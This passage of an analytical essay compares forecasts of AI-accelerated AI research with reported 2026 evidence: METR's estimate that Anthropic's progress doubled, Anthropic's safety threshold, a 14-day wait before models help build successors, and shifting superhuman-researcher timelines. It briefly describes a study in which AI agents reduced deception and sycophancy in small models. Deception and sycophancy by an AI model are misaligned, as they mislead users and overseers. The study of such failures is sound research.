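The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, but it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed its assumptions, for example about how the difficulty of tasks is distributed, its estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these versions fitted the data about equally well. Including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. Perhaps the index understated Anthropic's earlier scores, or perhaps other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks. Anthropic's progress may also have been unusually slow before October 2025, which would make the later pace look faster.

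The index alone therefore leaves much doubt about the size of the speed-up, but METR also relied on internal evidence that it could not publish. From all the evidence, most of the team judged that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks at about twice the pace of March 2024 to October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times that pace would not have surprised them. METR was unsure how far the result carries over to messier work, because AI can most easily practise on tasks with clear instructions and gradable answers.

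### How much of it was AI?

METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training did not explain the change. It thought causes other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025. One researcher said hiring was probably the biggest reason for the speed-up. By October 2026, METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration, but it called this judgement substantially uncertain. Anthropic's staff did not agree on a figure.

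Another researcher's account suggests how AI could have this effect without doing anything brilliant. People used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to code. Once AI wrote the code, they tried far more ideas. But even if an experiment takes only an afternoon to set up, researchers may still have to wait for a training run, and the extra experiments may all fail.

Most of this is AI helping people do research. METR reported that AI could not yet, on its own, make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training a model, though researchers described "signs of life". On that description, Anthropic was somewhere between giving every researcher an AI assistant and automating all its coding, and well short of a full handover. Even so, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would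 stop progress from accelerating further over the next year.

Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it was protecting information that could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said many of METR's conclusions matched his own but that it was "hard to say exactly how much" AI was speeding up research.

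METR kept control of its conclusions and could disclose where redactions mattered. It acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgement more than is ideal, and that criticising redactions might lose it access to companies in future, which gives it some reason to soften its criticism. But its conclusion was more alarming than the one Anthropic had published in August, so it was not simply repeating the company's account.

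### Anthropic's threshold

In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research a good deal but had not yet doubled the pace. It was less definite in the private version, where its central estimate was a factor just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators, and thought "roughly two" would have been more informative to the public than "less than two".

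The difference between 1.97 and 2 matters because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold there. According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Anthropic meets it when two conditions hold:

1. The company observes, or expects, overall progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to research.
2. The acceleration is plausibly due to AI automating research, and not to more computing power or other inputs.

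METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold. In early November, Anthropic told prospective investors in its S-1, the filing a US company makes before selling shares to the public, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. When it amended the filing on 10 November, it announced that it had met the threshold. It said it based this on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

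The policy treats an expected doubling the same as an observed one, so the wording did not change whether Anthropic had met the threshold, but it left disagreement over whether the doubling had already happened. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, read METR's findings as showing that it had. That is a reasonable reading, but METR's baseline is the pace from March 2024 to October 2025, whereas the policy refers to the fastest sustained pace before AI helped much. If Anthropic had an earlier period of faster progress, the same evidence would show a smaller speedup.

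At the end of November, Anthropic postponed the start of pretraining for its next Claude model from November to January, to improve security and alignment. It also introduced a 14-day wait before it uses a new model to help improve later ones (Gangwar, 2026, *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*). Such a rule only makes sense at a company whose models already help to build their successors, and nothing in the 2021 story would have required one.

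### From twice as fast to AI 2027's multiplier

METR's figure covers acceleration from any cause and in all progress, including the part that comes from more computing power. AI 2027's AI R&D progress multiplier counts only AI's effect on algorithmic progress. A doubling in METR's sense is therefore a much bigger change than a multiplier of 2, which in the scenario makes overall progress only 1.5 times as fast.

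Cotra also worked backwards from METR's result to how much faster AI must be making the researchers themselves. If overall progress doubles while computing power grows at its old rate, algorithms have to make up the difference. She estimated that they must be improving about 2 to 3 times as fast. But finding better algorithms takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, then:

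pace of algorithmic progress ∝ √(labour × computing power for experiments)

With no extra computing power, making algorithms improve twice as fast takes 4 times as much labour, and 3 times as fast takes 9 times as much (3²). Researchers who move faster also use up the easy improvements sooner, so they need still more help to keep up. Cotra thought that after several months, the necessary speed-up might be about 10 times. That is close to the 12 times in the Slack polls, although her figure is very uncertain and the polls are poor evidence on their own.

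| What is speeding up at Anthropic, October 2026 | How many times faster | Who estimated it |
|---|---|---|
| Overall progress, from all causes | 2 (1.3 to 3) | METR |
| Overall progress, from AI only | 1.7 | AI Futures Project |
| Algorithmic progress | 2 to 3 | Cotra |
| Researchers' work | About 10 | Cotra |
| Staff at their own work | About 12 | Staff polls |

The figure of 1.7 comes from Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, a group that includes Kokotajlo. It fits METR's guess about AI's share, since 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale is 2^0.8 ≈ 1.74. AI 2027's assumption that algorithms account for half of normal progress then gives a rough multiplier:

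0.5 × multiplier + 0.5 = 1.7, so the multiplier is 2.4

In AI 2027, OpenBrain has a multiplier of 2 at the end of 2026 and 3 in January 2027. By this calculation, Anthropic was one or two months ahead of the scenario. Lifland and colleagues put the lead at five months. The estimates may differ because the multiplier compares AI with people working on the same problems, and the problems of late 2026 are harder than those of 2024. The simple formula therefore understates how much AI is helping a company that keeps up a doubled pace on harder problems.

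The uncertainty is much larger than either lead. If AI's share stays at 80%, METR's range of 1.3 to 3 corresponds to multipliers from about 1.5 to 3.8. In AI 2027, the multiplier rises through that whole range between early 2026 and just before March 2027, when OpenBrain has automated coding.

In 2023, Kokotajlo expected engineers working at ten times human speed to make most of OpenAI's research about ten times faster, while Cotra expected a smaller gain. If Cotra's new estimates are roughly right, Anthropic's researchers have something like that tenfold help, and their algorithms are improving 2 to 3 times as fast. That is much closer to what she expected, though it rests on her own estimates.

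### Research ideas and research judgement

In the 2021 story, the models of 2025 produce almost nothing but plausible-sounding garbage when researchers ask them for ideas about alignment. By August 2026, AI could do much better, at least on problems with a measurable result. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues had AI agents work as alignment researchers at Anthropic. The agents tried to reduce ten failures, such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), in small open models. They succeeded, and their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

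When a failure can be measured, an agent can try a method, check whether the failure becomes less common and discard what doesn't work, much as tests picked out Codex's working programs. An agent's best result could be good even if most of its attempts were bad, provided it had enough attempts and a reliable score. The experiment also used small models and failures that people had already described, so it did not test whether AI could notice a new kind of failure in a frontier model.

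Judging a proposal before anyone has tried it is harder. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) gave models 92 pairs of AI safety proposals and asked which proposal in each pair was better. The best model agreed with experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans.

A model that picked at random would get at least 60% of the 92 pairs (about 55) right about 4% of the time. If ten models all guessed, the best of them would do that well about a third of the time, so the best result is only weak evidence that any of the models could judge proposals at all. When Sarah Wang reran the test in November with newer models, two scored near chance and one, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored below it. The drop suggests that this skill has not improved along with the others, but it does not show that the newer models are worse, because random guessing on so few pairs can easily score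 anywhere between 40% and 60%.

Other evidence is more favourable to AI. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) mentioned preliminary results from P-Zero Research in which the model Opus 5 matched human experts at research taste. Those tasks had verifiable answers, whereas TASTE relied on experts' opinions. AI may be good at judging which experiment will raise a score but poor at judging which safety proposal is sound. That would be a problem for anyone hoping to hand alignment research to AI at the same time as other research.

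### Grading AI 2027

AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, published early in 2026, compares the group's own forecasts for 2025 with what happened. It scores each forecast by pace, with 1 meaning that reality moved as fast as the scenario and 0.5 meaning that it moved half as fast. Overall, quantitative progress was at about 65% of the predicted pace, and most of the qualitative predictions were on track.

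The graders averaged over categories so that the seven predictions about computing power would not dominate the total. A plain average over all 15 predictions gives 75%.

| Forecast for 2025 | AI 2027 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading developer's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Date of a $500 billion valuation | June | October |
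| Leading developer's lead over its rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

Progress on the length of coding tasks could count as slightly ahead or well behind, depending on the baseline. It was 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of the original forecasting model in which the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, but only 0.66 times the pace of the mistaken curve originally published.

AI was speeding up research less than AI 2027 had predicted. The authors had lowered their estimate of how much AI was helping in early 2025, so their new estimate for the end of 2025 was about the same as their original estimate for the beginning of the scenario. AI was helping a lot with coding but less with other parts of research, whereas OpenBrain's Agent-1 is great at helping with AI research in general.

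They then stretched the rest of the scenario to match. In AI 2027, takeoff spans 2027, which is 21 to 32 months after publication. At 65% of the pace, that becomes about 32 to 49 months, or late 2027 to mid-2029. The method assumes reality will follow the same path at a constant fraction of the speed. But most of the scenario's later speed comes from AI accelerating AI research, so a small delay in that process could grow into a large one or disappear within months.

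In August, the authors regraded the scenario after dropping some old forecasts and estimated that progress was at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace. They thought the early 2026 chapter, titled "Coding Automation", was very accurate. They found the mid-2026 chapter less accurate, because China had apparently not merged its AI projects and security at Anthropic and OpenAI was worse than at the scenario's OpenBrain. The authors were assessing their own work, but they published their quantitative grades in a spreadsheet that others can check.

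### Four forecasts in twelve months

The authors also kept changing their forecasts during the grading. For most of the year, their main milestone was the automated coder, the point at which a leading developer would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In November they focused on a later milestone, the superhuman AI researcher, the point at which a company would rather do without human researchers than without AI.

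| Forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median | Main reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Automated coder in late 2029 | Automated coder in early 2032 | A new model, with a lower estimate of how much AI would speed up research before it could do all the coding |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | AI was handling longer coding tasks sooner than expected |
| August 2026 | Slightly earlier | Slightly earlier | New methods gave similar dates |
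| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher in 2027 | Superhuman AI researcher in 2027 | METR's assessment of Anthropic |

AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explains the change in April. New models, including Claude Opus 4.6, had kept to the fast trend in the length of tasks AI could do. Kokotajlo lowered his estimate of how long this length took to double from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland lowered his from 5.5 to 4.5. Opus 4.6 also impressed Kokotajlo enough that he lowered the task length he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one. The coding agent Claude Code had also reached $2.5 billion in annualised revenue nine months after its release.

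The August update tried to rely less on task lengths, since nobody knows what length corresponds to an automated coder. It used revenue, and also the speed-up that AI gives to a developer's programmers. A speed-up of 1 means no help, so the authors tracked the amount above 1 and assumed that it would keep doubling at a steady rate. Kokotajlo guessed that the speed-up was currently 2, that the excess doubled every five months and that an automated coder would correspond to a speed-up of 20:

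log₂((20 − 1) / (2 − 1)) ≈ 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months

That gives May 2028, close to his earlier date. He was struck that all three methods agreed, and became somewhat more confident.

Less than three months later, that confidence looked misplaced. If Cotra was right that researchers at Anthropic were getting about ten times as much done in October, the company had reached a level that Kokotajlo's simple calculation would have put in about December 2027. The project's full model had done no better, since even Kokotajlo's version, the most aggressive one, gave a less than 4% chance that AI would be making overall progress at least 1.7 times as fast by November. Mowshowitz reports that Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher whose estimates the project had used, had also expected a smaller speed-up, of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

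Before the assessment, Kokotajlo had given even odds that a superhuman AI researcher would arrive before 2029, which was earlier than any of his co-authors' estimates. In November, all of them thought it would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development much. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would beat top human experts at virtually every task before 2028. They used several methods to estimate when the superhuman researcher would arrive.

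| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent trend in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extend Anthropic's data on how far it has automated its research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Extend the rate at which AI's help grows with its ability | July or December 2027 |
| Extend staff's own estimates of their speed-up | Mid-2028 |
| Keep only the runs of the project's model in which AI makes progress 1.7 times as fast by November 2026 | February 2027 |

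The agreement is less impressive than it looks, because most of these methods use data from one company, and some use the same data. The last method also keeps only runs the model had treated as very unlikely. If the real speed-up reached 1.7 for a reason the model leaves out, those runs may be a poor guide to what comes next. When the authors also required the speed-up to have been only 1.2 in May, the forecast moved later. They could not settle on why their model had been wrong, and said they had published quickly because the subject was urgent.

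So the November forecast is based mainly on METR's judgement, which is based partly on evidence Anthropic redacted. Someone who put more weight on the 1.4 that METR got when it included other developers would have much less reason to move as far as Lifland and colleagues did. Mowshowitz changed his mind only slightly, because the companies had been giving similar warnings for some time, and he thought anyone who was very surprised had made a mistake earlier.

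The forecasters' dates for this milestone had ended up close to the one in AI 2027, August 2027, after moving away from it for much of the previous year. They had shifted their dates by years in both directions because of evidence about how much AI was helping with research. The 2021 story includes no estimate of this.

### 2026 in the two stories and at the developers

Most of the evidence in the last column comes from Anthropic, the only developer for which METR has published an assessment of this kind. Progress at other developers may have been slower or just less visible.

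| Inside AI developers in 2026 | The 2021 story | AI 2027 | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | Not described | AI quickly solves well-specified problems, and people divide up the work | AI wrote roughly seven-eighths or more of Anthropic's code, and agents delegated hours of work to other agents |
| Direction of research | Not described; human experts design new systems in 2025 | People decide what to do and check the results | People were still in charge, with early signs of more independent work by AI |
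| Effect of AI on overall progress | None mentioned; steady trends up to 2025 | 1.25 times as fast early in the year, 1.5 times at the end | About 1.7 times as fast at Anthropic in October, with wide uncertainty |
| AI's own research ideas | Nearly all bad in 2025, and not mentioned for 2026 | Research taste is still a weakness in January 2027 | Better than experienced researchers' ideas on ten measurable problems, but models were near chance at judging safety proposals |
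| Limits on using AI to build AI | None | None; OpenBrain automates as much as it can | Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait and delayed training its next model |
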